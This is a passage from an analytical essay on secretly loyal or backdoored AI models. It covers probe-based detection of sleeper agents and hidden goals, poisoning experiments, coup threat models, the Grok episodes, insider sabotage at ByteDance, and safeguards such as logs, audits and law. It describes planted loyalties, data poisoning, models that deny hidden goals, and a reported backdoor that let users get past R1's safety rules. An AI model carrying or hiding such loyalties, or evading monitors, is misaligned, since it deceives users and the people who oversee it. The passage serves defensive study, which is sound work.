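These figures measure how often an alarm was right, not how many planted conversations the monitor caught. On average, 100 conversations would include about 12, 6 and 3 planted ones, so the monitor probably gave the top rating to between a third and a half of them. Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But the monitor also flagged two harmless conversations in every sample. At that rate, a dataset of a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms, so if one flag were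 enough, every developer would constantly be investigating.

The planted conversations were also about political violence, which any monitor should flag. A few hundred polite recommendations of a bicycle would be much harder to pick out. Kwon describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which models learned to favour the United Kingdom from training text after filters had removed every overt reference to the country. A judge model given exact details of how the attack worked could not stop it. Kwon points out that naming Britain as a favourite country is very different from scheming on its behalf. It is similar, though, to preferring Northwick.

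### Looking inside the model

Lamerton and Roger did not examine their models' internal activity, though earlier research gives some reason to think that doing so would have worked better. They recount that in January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training meant to remove them may teach a model to hide them. Three months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected such backdoored models, known as "sleeper agents", with simple probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Nobody yet knew whether probes would also catch a model trained to evade them.

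In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a game in which some researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and others had to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from the program that graded the model's answers during training. Under realistic conditions, asking the model never revealed the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams identified it by breaking the model's internal activity down into features that people could interpret, while *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* attributes their success to finding the training data that had implanted it.

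Later findings make these successes look less general. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared models that had been trained in different ways to show the same quirk equally strongly. An "activation oracle", a tool that interprets a model's internal activity, performed much better on some of these models than on others. A tool that works on a researcher's test model could therefore miss the same behaviour in a model that somebody tampered with in another way.

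There is also some doubt about what the test models have learned. *Did you lie?* (2026) lists many of them, including a set called AuditBench, which covers 14 hidden behaviours and whose models were trained not to confess. It warns that when open-weight models do not write out their reasoning, it is hard to rule out that they have only learned a response, with no hidden belief behind it. Lamerton and Roger's models are of this type, so they may have learned to encourage a certain sort of user without any notion of what is good for the politician.

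Newer work tries to detect the concealment itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used eight models built on Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer model than Qwen-2.5, each with a hidden goal that it denied having. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about one it did not have, so that a probe would have to distinguish lies from honest denials. According to the paper's subtitle, probes can catch deception that a model does not put into words. An auditor still has to ask about the right goal, but checking a list of possible principals would be much quicker with a probe than with 20 conversations per guess.

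### Why the leaders of AI companies?

Nobody would go to this much trouble over bicycles. The fear behind most of the research is that somebody could use secretly loyal AI to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of planting such loyalties. The argument rests on five premises:

1. AI will surpass the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.
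2. Governments, armies and AI companies will let such systems replace many of their staff.
3. It is possible to make these systems secretly loyal in a way that testers can't easily detect.
4. The head of an AI project can do this with fewer people in a position to object than anybody else.
5. Control of a minority of the systems may be enough.

Forethought notes broad disagreement about the first premise. It reports that in 2025 many researchers and industry leaders found it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years, but claims only that this is probable enough to be worth exploring. Replacing staff with AI matters because even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers who can refuse to shoot and officials who can refuse to sign. An AI system that takes over their work will refuse only if someone has built it to.

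The same point explains the focus on company leaders. Today, a chief executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would have to involve engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems do the engineers' work and follow the executive's orders, the executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the one it built, until loyal systems ended up in military robots. An executive with sole access to the most capable models could also use them to hide the loyalty from outside testers.

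The claim that a minority is enough comes from the history of coups. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with one of the report's three authors, Davidson cites a book by Naunihal Singh. According to Singh, soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a plotter's main task is to convince them the coup has already succeeded. Davidson thinks that if 10% of AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could win.

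Unlike Forethought, Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with AI models and insiders only moderately likely. But they consider attacks of every kind, including sabotage of a rival's weapons, while Forethought asks who could take over a country. They also single out executives as a special danger, because executives can override security controls and influence the reviews that might expose them.

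Secret loyalty in today's models would probably gain a principal very little. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that all its risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than existing systems. Banerjee and Aarne likewise judged in 2026 that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf. The experiments support them, because the loyalty they produced was too unreliable for a coup. Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty in 70% of familiar conversations but less often when Petri varied the approach, and the diluted versions almost never did.

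Forethought replies that work on defences has to start early so that they are ready before the capability arrives. Kwon gives another reason to start early, because developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other models, and if the first successful loyalty gets into the monitors, the next will be much harder to find. A principal who only wants to sell something or sway an argument also doesn't need a model that can overthrow a government, since a slight preference across millions of conversations would already be worth paying for.

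The least supported premise is that a loyalty would survive from one generation of models to the next. No experiment described here has shown this, and a planted goal could easily change as it is passed on. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that an executive might hand power to systems that seem loyal but actually have other goals. That risk would deter a cautious plotter, but the essay suggests that many would probably accept a 90% chance of disaster for a 10% chance of absolute power. Passing on a loyalty also requires tampering with the next model's training, so developers know which systems to watch.

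Forethought's argument is best read as conditional. If AI systems come to do most of the work inside an AI company and obey its chief executive, that person will have a better opportunity to plant a secret loyalty than any spy or disgruntled engineer. The argument isn't evidence that any current executive has tried.

### Do the cases qualify?

None of the cases involves a proven secret loyalty. They fall short in different ways.

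| Episode | Is there a principal? | Did the model serve the principal? | Was this undisclosed? | Was it in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | No | No | Does not arise | Alleged damage only |
| Grok, February 2025 | Musk and Trump | Weakly | Yes, until users extracted the prompt | No |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No, according to xAI |
| Grok, July 2025, old lines | None apparent | No | Yes | No, according to xAI |
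| Grok, July 2025, published lines | Musk, arguably | Unknown | No | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Musk, or xAI's owner | Unknown | Yes, until users noticed | Probably |

The ByteDance case is the simplest. Even if Tian did everything his former colleagues allege, the damaged models had no loyalty to him. He may have gained from the damage, but the models did nothing on his behalf.

The February instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation comes surprisingly close to a secret loyalty. It favoured two particular people, and xAI had not told users about it. The company said Musk had no part in it, but a model can be loyal to someone who had no part in making it so. However, the favouritism came from a sentence in the prompt rather than a disposition in the model. It lasted only as long as that sentence stayed in the prompt, and anyone who asked Grok for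 its instructions could see the sentence.

The new line in May met the condition of secrecy because it was not published, but it is unclear whose interests the remarks about South Africa served. Musk had an interest in the subject, but so did many others. The old lines that returned in July made Grok echo whoever it was talking to, which is almost the opposite of loyalty. The lines xAI published that month may have moved Grok towards Musk's politics, but anyone could read them, so any loyalty they created was open rather than secret.

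Grok 4 is the only serious candidate for a secret loyalty, and Kwon and colleagues use it as an illustration. Their abstract describes a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views before answering some sensitive questions. "Systematically" is a strong word, because the July testers saw this behaviour only some of the time. The cause was probably in the weights, and the company had not told users about the behaviour. But the model did not hide it, since the searches were visible in the log under the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views".

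Nobody has properly tested whether Grok 4 met the condition of serving Musk's interests. Its searches for his opinions fit better with the weaker form of loyalty, in which a model gives someone's word too much weight, because looking up his opinions does not in itself help him. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* mentions the searches as a possible accidental loyalty. If the definition requires intent, Grok 4 does not meet it on present evidence, because xAI called the behaviour unintended and nobody has shown otherwise.

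If the definition didn't require intent, the leniency towards xAI that Finke and Casper measured in later versions of Grok would be a stronger candidate for secret loyalty than the searches, because it benefits a particular company and they measured it across thousands of answers. But models from three other companies showed the same leniency, though less of it. The term would then cover all of these models as well as a plot to seize power, so an accusation would have to specify a "planted" secret loyalty.

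If Grok 4 had a principal, one experiment could at least show who that was. A tester could tell the model that another company, with a different owner, had built it, and then ask about Israel and Palestine again. If the model still searched for Musk's posts, it was deferring to him personally, but if it looked up the new owner, it was deferring to whoever owned its developer.

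## Who could implant a behaviour, and what would stop them

Anyone who plants a loyalty in a model needs it to go unnoticed for a long time. Past cases give some idea of how long different changes lasted before someone found them.

| Case | Who acted | What changed | Who noticed | Evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, who admits only to stopping jobs | Training jobs; allegedly also code, data and weights | A team member | Altered code on one machine, then login records | Ten days (Tian), two months (ByteDance) or over four (former colleagues) |
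| Beijing, 2024 | Wang | Stored models and training material | Maintenance staff | A deletion command that was still running | Over 17 hours |
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee, according to xAI | Prompt | Users | Grok's visible reasoning and the prompt it recited | Unknown |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone xAI did not name | Prompt | Users | Remarks about South Africa in unrelated replies | Hours |
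| Grok, July 2025, old lines | xAI engineers, by accident, according to xAI | Code that supplied the bot's instructions | Users and xAI staff | Antisemitic posts | Overnight; 16 hours until xAI switched the bot off |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Nobody known | Probably the weights | Users | Searches in the log | A day after release |

The table can include only changes that somebody noticed, so it says nothing about how long a well-hidden one would last.

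### Why some changes surface in hours

Anyone on X could read Grok's replies in May 2025, and it took no expertise to see that comments about South African farmers didn't belong in an answer about baseball salaries. Far fewer people saw the failures at ByteDance, and they were engineers who were used to training runs failing for innocent reasons.

It is also much quicker to test a suspicion about a prompt. An engineer can delete a line, ask the same question again and see within seconds whether the answer changes. In a training cluster, an engineer who suspects one component has to replace it, restart the run and wait. Suppose that failures come at random, once every T hours on average. If the component is innocent, the run may still survive for t hours by luck, and the chance of that is:

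P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−t/T)

The former colleagues say that the training of Goku, the video generator, at first failed every day or two. That is about 36 hours between failures, so the engineer would have to wait three times as long, or four and a half days, before the chance of being misled fell to 5%. Checking ten components one after another would take a month and a half. When the run later failed every two or three hours, a check would have taken less than a day, so heavier damage should have been easier to trace.

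A saboteur who hears the engineers' plans can change the code in response, so a component they have already checked could later cause the problem. Anonymous accusers claimed in October 2024 that Tian rewrote his code in response to ideas he heard at troubleshooting meetings. Tian denies interfering with anyone except the intern he calls A.

A planted preference for Northwick would reach as many users as Grok's remarks about South Africa but would be far less conspicuous. If a chatbot gives N answers an hour, a fraction p of them show the behaviour, and a fraction q of the people who see it become suspicious, the average wait for the first suspicious user is:

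wait = 1 / (N × p × q)

Suppose the chatbot gives a million answers an hour, one in 10,000 recommends a Northwick, and one in 50,000 readers of those recommendations wonders why. It would then take about three weeks for the first reader to become suspicious. These numbers are invented, but they show that a large audience is much less useful for detection when each answer looks normal. The suspicious reader would also have only one bicycle recommendation as evidence, whereas a single screenshot was enough to embarrass xAI.

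### An intern or junior engineer

An intern could plant the preference alone. Yan and colleagues needed only 520 doctored examples to change Alpaca's answers. The intern would need permission to add to the post-training data, and colleagues who did not check the additions closely. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) says that companies often give interns critical roles, and treats the ByteDance case as a sign of poor security management.

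The most direct safeguard is least-privilege access, under which people can change only what their current work requires. Under this rule, Tian could have run his own jobs but could not have stopped A's. Research groups find the rule hard to maintain because people share machines, borrow code and move between projects, and old permissions pile up. Wang's former password still worked about a month after his company had said that staff would lose access to the old servers. Least-privilege access also does little to stop an intern whose job is to write training examples, because that intern needs the same access as someone planting a behaviour.

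Many firms therefore require a second person to read and approve a change before it takes effect. This ought to work well for prompts, which are short and in plain English. But according to eWeek, Babuschkin said that xAI's code reviewers had missed the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. It isn't clear whether they read the line and let it through or never saw it. xAI seems to have had some form of code review by then, but it didn't stop an instruction that named the company's owner.

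Training data is harder to review than a prompt. If 1% of the examples praise Northwick and a reviewer reads 100 at random, the reviewer has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing none of them. Any that the reviewer does see will look like polite bicycle recommendations.

Interns are also easy to punish. ByteDance reported Tian's conduct to his university and an industry alliance, according to *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉* (廖, 2024). People at the company said it sued him partly to prevent a repeat. The threat of such penalties probably deters most people at the start of a career, if they expect the company to identify them.

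### A senior engineer

Senior engineers may maintain the training code, administer the cluster and approve other people's changes. Their work requires wide access, so they keep much of it even under a least-privilege rule, and colleagues tend to approve their changes. A senior engineer who wanted to make the model favour Northwick could do it without an accomplice, and would need at most one careless reviewer to approve the change.

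Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review. *Manipulation of the system prompt*, from heise online, points out that the company did not explain how an unauthorized person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. The person may have had unusually broad permissions, or the review may have been only a custom that anyone with access to the prompt could ignore.

Logs matter more for senior engineers, because they are harder to prevent from acting. At ByteDance, login records reportedly narrowed the search to two people once the team knew which machine to examine. An engineer who administers the logs could delete such an entry, so a firm should keep them on a separate system run by other people. It can also chain the entries together with checksums:

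h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

Here H is the function that computes the checksum, and h(n) is the checksum stored with entry n. Because each checksum depends on the one before, altering an old entry changes every later checksum. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest checksum can detect the alteration.

Even a log that nobody can alter doesn't show why someone took an action. An entry showing that an engineer added a file of examples on 3 May looks the same whether the examples are about cooking or Northwick. People also tend to read logs only after something has visibly gone wrong.

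A developer can keep records that link a model's weights to the data and code that produced them. For each training run, it stores checksums of the starting weights, the dataset, the code and the finished weights. If someone later notices an implanted behaviour, investigators can trace it to particular training examples and then, through the logs, to the person who added them. The records also make it harder to swap in a version trained in secret, because a model with no recorded origin would stand out.

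These records are useful only if the listed data really produced the weights. To prove that, someone would have to repeat the training, which for the larger Olmo 3 model would mean another 47 days for pre-training alone. An auditor could instead repeat a short stretch between two saved checkpoints, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. This would expose a false record for that stretch, but not doctored examples that the developer had accurately recorded, so someone still has to read the data.

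### An executive

An executive can order a change, promise a promotion, bring forward a deadline or reassign a reviewer who objects. But to plant a behaviour today, an executive would need the help of at least one capable engineer, and probably the silence of several people who review the data, run the training and test the result.

If each of k people who know of the plan keeps quiet with probability s, and they decide independently, the chance that it stays secret is:

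P(secret) = s^k

If each person independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, the chance that everyone does is 81% for two people and 43% for eight. But people do not decide independently, because an executive can choose loyal staff, and each person's silence makes it easier for the next to stay silent. The executive can also divide the work so that far fewer people understand the plan than carry it out. For example, one team might collect examples of "helpful shopping advice" while another relaxes a filter on brand names.

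Safeguards against executives work better if they involve people who do not report to those executives. For example, if a company publishes its prompts, anyone can look for a line about Northwick, and staff can compare the public text with the one in use. But published prompts reveal nothing about the weights, and a company can publish an incomplete version, as xAI did in July 2025, or stop updating the text.

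Audits before release can also cover the weights. Forethought recommends that developers examine models, their training data and the training code for secret loyalties, and have several independent groups test whether models follow their published rules. Secret loyalties can be hard to detect, and Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests failed completely without the politician's name. An executive may also choose the auditors, decide how long they have and learn which tests they use. Keeping some tests secret from the people who train the model would make it harder to adjust the model until it passes.

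The lawsuit by Devin Kim, the engineer who says xAI fired him for complaining about safety, is mainly about Jimmy Ba, an executive and co-founder who supervised him. Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, notes that the lawsuit does not primarily blame Musk. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing but Ba flouted Musk's directives. Kim alleges that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was to present his safety findings to the company's leaders.

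The complaint also alleges that Ba misrepresented measurements of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing required by the European Union. It claims that Ba would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that "Mr. Musk ultimately had to intervene", according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Ba left xAI in February 2026. When the suit became public in June, no court had tested the claims, and xAI and SpaceX had not responded to requests for comment, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*.

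Kim led the development of tools for post-training research, so he worked close to the stage where planting a behaviour in Grok would be easiest, though he does not allege that anybody did so. If a supervisor can dismiss someone in that position for raising concerns, the company loses a person well placed to notice doctored data. Kim also describes an owner who restrained an executive, which is the opposite of what one former employee told The Verge about Musk's attitude to safety. In both accounts, how seriously xAI took safety depended on what its leaders wanted.

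### An owner

An owner needs much the same help as an executive but has nobody above him to stop the plan. He can dismiss a reviewer who objects and a manager who supports the reviewer. Internal safeguards therefore seem to bind the staff but not the owner, who can order people to waive them.

Internal controls largely can't prevent an owner from changing how a model behaves. Employees administer every permission, approval rule and release test, and the owner can tell them what to do. He may not even need to have a control changed or bypassed. The Decoder reports that xAI sometimes adjusted Grok's prompt directly in response to Musk's complaints, and nothing suggests that these edits broke a rule. Review by a second engineer is meant to catch a colleague acting alone, but an engineer who makes an edit the owner wants is carrying out company policy, so the reviewer will probably approve it.

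But people can notice a waiver. If Northwick's new owner wants to keep the praise secret, he can't announce that the review of training data will stop. He has to ask someone for a quiet exception, and that person then knows he wanted one. So even when safeguards can't prevent an owner from acting, they increase the number of people he must trust.

It is also harder for an owner to suppress evidence than to waive a rule if some of the evidence is kept outside the company. Suppose the developer sends the latest checksum of its logs to an outside auditor every evening. If the owner ordered staff to stop sending it, the auditor would notice the gap. If he had them rewrite last month's entries, the logs would no longer match the auditor's checksums. He could still have someone enter false information in the first place, or train a model on machines that are not connected to the logs, so the auditor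 would also need a reliable list of the company's machines and what they were doing.

Forethought thinks security against secret loyalties should be strong enough to withstand senior executives. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many protections, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. A leader acting alone cannot remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. Other protections are harder to abolish if they cost little and most staff understand why they exist. A leader who sees no clear opportunity to seize power may also never consider it.

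The argument about government oversight is weaker if the plotter is in the government, and Forethought itself lists heads of state among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. An owner on good terms with the head of state may have little to fear from an inspector. Oversight is much more promising against ordinary commercial slant, such as praise for Northwick, when the government has no stake in bicycle sales.

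Forethought also argues that even powerful people have reason to accept limits, since none of them knows who will end up in control. For example, an owner with nothing yet to hide could give an outside auditor a contractual right to publish its findings. Such limits should appeal more to owners who think a rival may get ahead than to those who already expect to win, who have less to gain.

### Auditors, laws and people who refuse

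A developer's owner cannot dismiss an outside auditor's boss, but he usually pays the auditor's fee. An auditor who visits for two weeks also sees only the records that staff choose to provide. An embedded evaluator answers to another organisation but works inside the developer for longer, and so could watch data enter a training run and talk to the people who prepared it.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, and committed Anthropic to having them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which is an endorsement but not a pledge. Evaluators who only measure a model's capabilities would learn little about whom it favours. To look for a hidden loyalty, they would need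 the training data, the logs and permission to publish their findings.

Later that month, six companies including xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. These are the right kinds of measures for restraining an owner, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A board committee also offers little protection if the owner can replace the board.

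Two earlier measures have more legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model secretly trained to sway voters could count as manipulation, but one that slightly favours a bicycle maker probably would not. The chapter also covers insider threats and checking training data for tampering, which would help against any hidden loyalty. But regulators depend heavily on information from the company, and Kim's claim about Grok Code 1, if true, shows how an executive could exploit that.

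California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by people inside or outside the company. The word "unauthorized" may not cover changes that an owner orders. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A hidden loyalty that could lead to a violent coup might qualify, but a commercial or political slant would not.

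SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on the data team who discovers the Northwick examples might therefore not be protected, both because the engineer's job is not to manage such risks and because nobody's life is at stake. The new rules took effect more than three months after Kim was dismissed, too late to protect him. His suit relies on California's labour laws, which protect employees who report unlawful or unsafe practices.

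| Measure | What could bind an owner | Does it cover hidden loyalties? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Duties to a regulator, for companies that sign | Some, if they create one of the four named risks; its security measures could help with others |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | Published safety plans; protection for some staff who report | Only those that could cause a catastrophe |
| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on what the evaluators may inspect |
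| White House accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors and board committees | Possibly, but nobody can enforce it |

Staff who refuse may be a stronger check than any of these, because an owner who cannot train a model himself depends on them. But a refusal does little to stop him if he can find someone else to do the work, and the person who refuses may lose a salary and valuable shares. Resigning is easier than reporting but less useful, because people who leave, as engineers at xAI did in February 2026, can no longer object to later orders. A report of a planted behaviour that includes the log entry and the dataset gives outsiders evidence they can check, even if the owner denies everything.

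### When models write most of the code

An owner could need to trust fewer people as AI systems take over work that people now do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure measures only who wrote the code. People may still have chosen the tasks, read the results and approved them, so it doesn't show that Anthropic needs 80% fewer people to change a model.

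The effect on secrecy depends on which jobs people keep. If an executive once needed eight people and now needs two, the chance that the plan stays secret rises from 43% to 81% in the example above. The number of people falls that far only if AI systems also take over reviewing and testing. If engineers stop writing training examples but still read them before each run, several people can still discover the plan.

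Models could also become a safeguard. Forethought recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. An executive cannot threaten such a system with dismissal or offer it shares, and it would apply the rule at any hour, so it might even be more reliable than an engineer who is afraid of losing a job.

The weakness is that someone controls the model too, and an executive could use a version without these restrictions. Forethought therefore also wants developers to prevent unauthorized access to such versions. Dividing the task may hide its purpose even better from AI systems than from people, since two engineers might discuss their work with each other. If one copy of a model writes shopping conversations and another adjusts a filter, neither has access to the other's work unless the developer gives them a shared record.

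AI systems leave a fuller written record than people, because their instructions and most of their actions are text that a developer can save. But no human team could read all of it, so other models would have to do most of the checking, and whoever controlled those models' instructions could tell them what to overlook. A developer could guard against this by requiring several named people, including at least one from another organisation, to approve every dataset used in post-training and every change to the checkers' instructions. An executive who wanted to implant a behaviour would then still need human accomplices, no matter how much of the code the models wrote.

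## From these cases to trust in a model's publisher

A company that downloads a model's weights takes no part in such approvals. It often knows little about the weights beyond who published them and in which country.

In the United States, the debate about Chinese open-weight models is mostly about the country they come from. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) compared Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The committees argued that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions,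 and that more and more of those developers "answer to Beijing".

The insider cases suggest a different argument:

1. People inside a developer can change its model without the knowledge of the firm or the public.
2. That power comes from access and authority, which firms in every country give to someone.
3. Outsiders cannot reliably find such a change in published weights.
4. So neither a publisher's nationality nor its good name settles whether anyone should trust its weights.

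### What a download would contain

The known cases only weakly support the first premise. They are crude, and none is a proven implant in published weights. Someone who downloaded the models would have received almost none of the recorded changes.

| Recorded change | Would it reach someone who downloads the weights? |
|---|---|
| Alleged damage at ByteDance, 2024 | Only if ByteDance had published the damaged copies |
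| Grok's instructions, February, May and July 2025 | No, because the system prompt is not part of the weights |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions | Probably, if xAI published Grok 4 and the user gave it a search tool |
| Leniency towards xAI in newer Grok models | Probably, if xAI published those models |

xAI's published Grok weights are older than all of this. In March 2024 xAI released Grok-1 as a raw base model, according to Geek News Central's *Elon Musk Says xAI Has Open Sourced Grok 2.5* (2025). Grok-1 had not been through post-training, the stage where Northwick's friend could most easily plant praise, but doctored pre-training data could still have affected it. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had trained and used in 2024, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*.

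The dates do not quite prove that the Grok 2.5 files are unaltered. xAI published them more than six weeks after the MechaHitler posts, and an outsider without a copy from 2024 has nothing to compare them with. There is no sign of tampering, but few people can check, since the model takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight large GPUs to run.

Musk also said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Grok 3's weights would be much more useful to researchers, because that model received the February instruction about Musk and Trump. They could run it with and without the 2025 prompts and measure how much of Grok's slant remained without them.

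Downloading a model protects its user against some insiders, because a copy on the user's own machine doesn't change when someone at the developer edits a prompt. But the copy also misses the developer's fixes, such as the prompt line xAI first used to correct Grok 4.

According to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. This is a good answer to the worry that a chatbot will send customers' data to China, but it doesn't address a disposition in the weights, which affects the model's behavior in the same way on anyone's server.

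The closest thing to a known implant in published weights came from outside the developer. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, R1 contained a backdoor that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government had put there.

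The experiments are better evidence than the cases for the first premise, which is about what insiders can do. Yan and colleagues changed Alpaca's opinions with doctored training data, and Lamerton and Roger gave three models a narrow loyalty. Both teams used far smaller models than today's best, and neither had to hide their work from colleagues. The premise is therefore well supported for modest slants and narrow triggers, but much less well supported for a model that schemes on someone's behalf.

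### The changes nobody noticed

The known cases are crude partly because people notice crude changes. Suppose that n published models contain a hidden implant, and that each implant has a chance d of coming to light. The chance that the public knows of none is:

P(no known implant) = (1 − d)^n

Nobody knows the real value of d, but if it is 1%, the chance of having no proven case is 61% when there are 50 models with implants and 5% when there are 300. We would expect no proven case if no implants existed, but the lack of one would also be unsurprising if there were dozens.

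None of this shows that hidden implants are common. American officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that nobody has ever established this with solid evidence. The officials could be right, but the lack of evidence does not support their claim.

The same problem distorts developers' reputations. Grok replies to people publicly on X, and in 2025 it displayed its reasoning and recited its prompt on request. A developer whose chatbot replies only in private chats and keeps its reasoning hidden could have made as many bad edits and still have a better reputation.

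Where testers look also matters. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. A tester who checks Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party will find slants of that kind and miss most others.

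Firms have reasons to keep some evidence private, but a regulator could still collect it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers report their defences against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit the details. A regulator could then compare reports from several firms, but people choosing a model would see nothing unless the regulator published its conclusions.

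### Access, and orders from the state

Every developer has to let someone touch the data and the weights, but some control this access far better than others. It is reasonable to prefer a publisher that requires two people to approve each dataset over one that lets interns overwrite each other's files. Good controls reduce the number of people who could change a model unnoticed, but so far they have not reduced it to zero. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

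A publisher's country is also a less reliable guide to the interests its model might serve, because an engineer in California could be working for another government. The legal deterrent in the United States is partly uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether the main American computer crime law covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately have.

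A state may compel a firm, which is a harder problem for the second premise. Two-person approval restrains an engineer and may slow an executive, but a firm's internal rules cannot bind a government. So a publisher's country matters, because governments have different powers over firms.

According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), developers in China must by law make their models reflect "Core Socialist Values" in both their training data and their answers, and the Cyberspace Administration of China must approve every generative AI service offered in the country. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the duty to filter content to a 2017 cybersecurity law and a set of 2020 rules, which carry penalties. These duties are public, and anyone can predict roughly how they will affect a model's answers about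 Taiwan.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is more worrying because it also covers secret requests. It obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports a warning based on this sort of duty from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. He says Chinese AI firms could hand over American companies' data if Beijing asked. The law does not mention AI models, and no public case shows Beijing using it to plant a behaviour in one. But its wording is broad enough to cover such a request, and a Chinese firm would find it very hard to refuse in public.

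The US government has used its powers mainly to decide who gets a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign national, which forced the company to switch both off worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The order cut off access to the models but did not change how they behaved. China may do something similar. In July it was apparently considering export restrictions on its own open-weight models, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

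In the best-known American attempt to make a company alter its product, a court ordered Apple in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the government may force a firm to write such code. The federal government can also influence developers through its spending. A July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" makes ideological neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies, which gives developers a reason to adjust their models but doesn't compel them to.

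The two countries therefore differ a good deal. An American firm that received a secret order to change a model's behaviour could challenge it in court, with a fair chance of winning or at least of making the dispute known. This is a reason to worry more about Chinese publishers, especially on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. American publishers still aren't safe, because their own insiders or owners could covertly change a model.

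### Finding a slant and finding its cause

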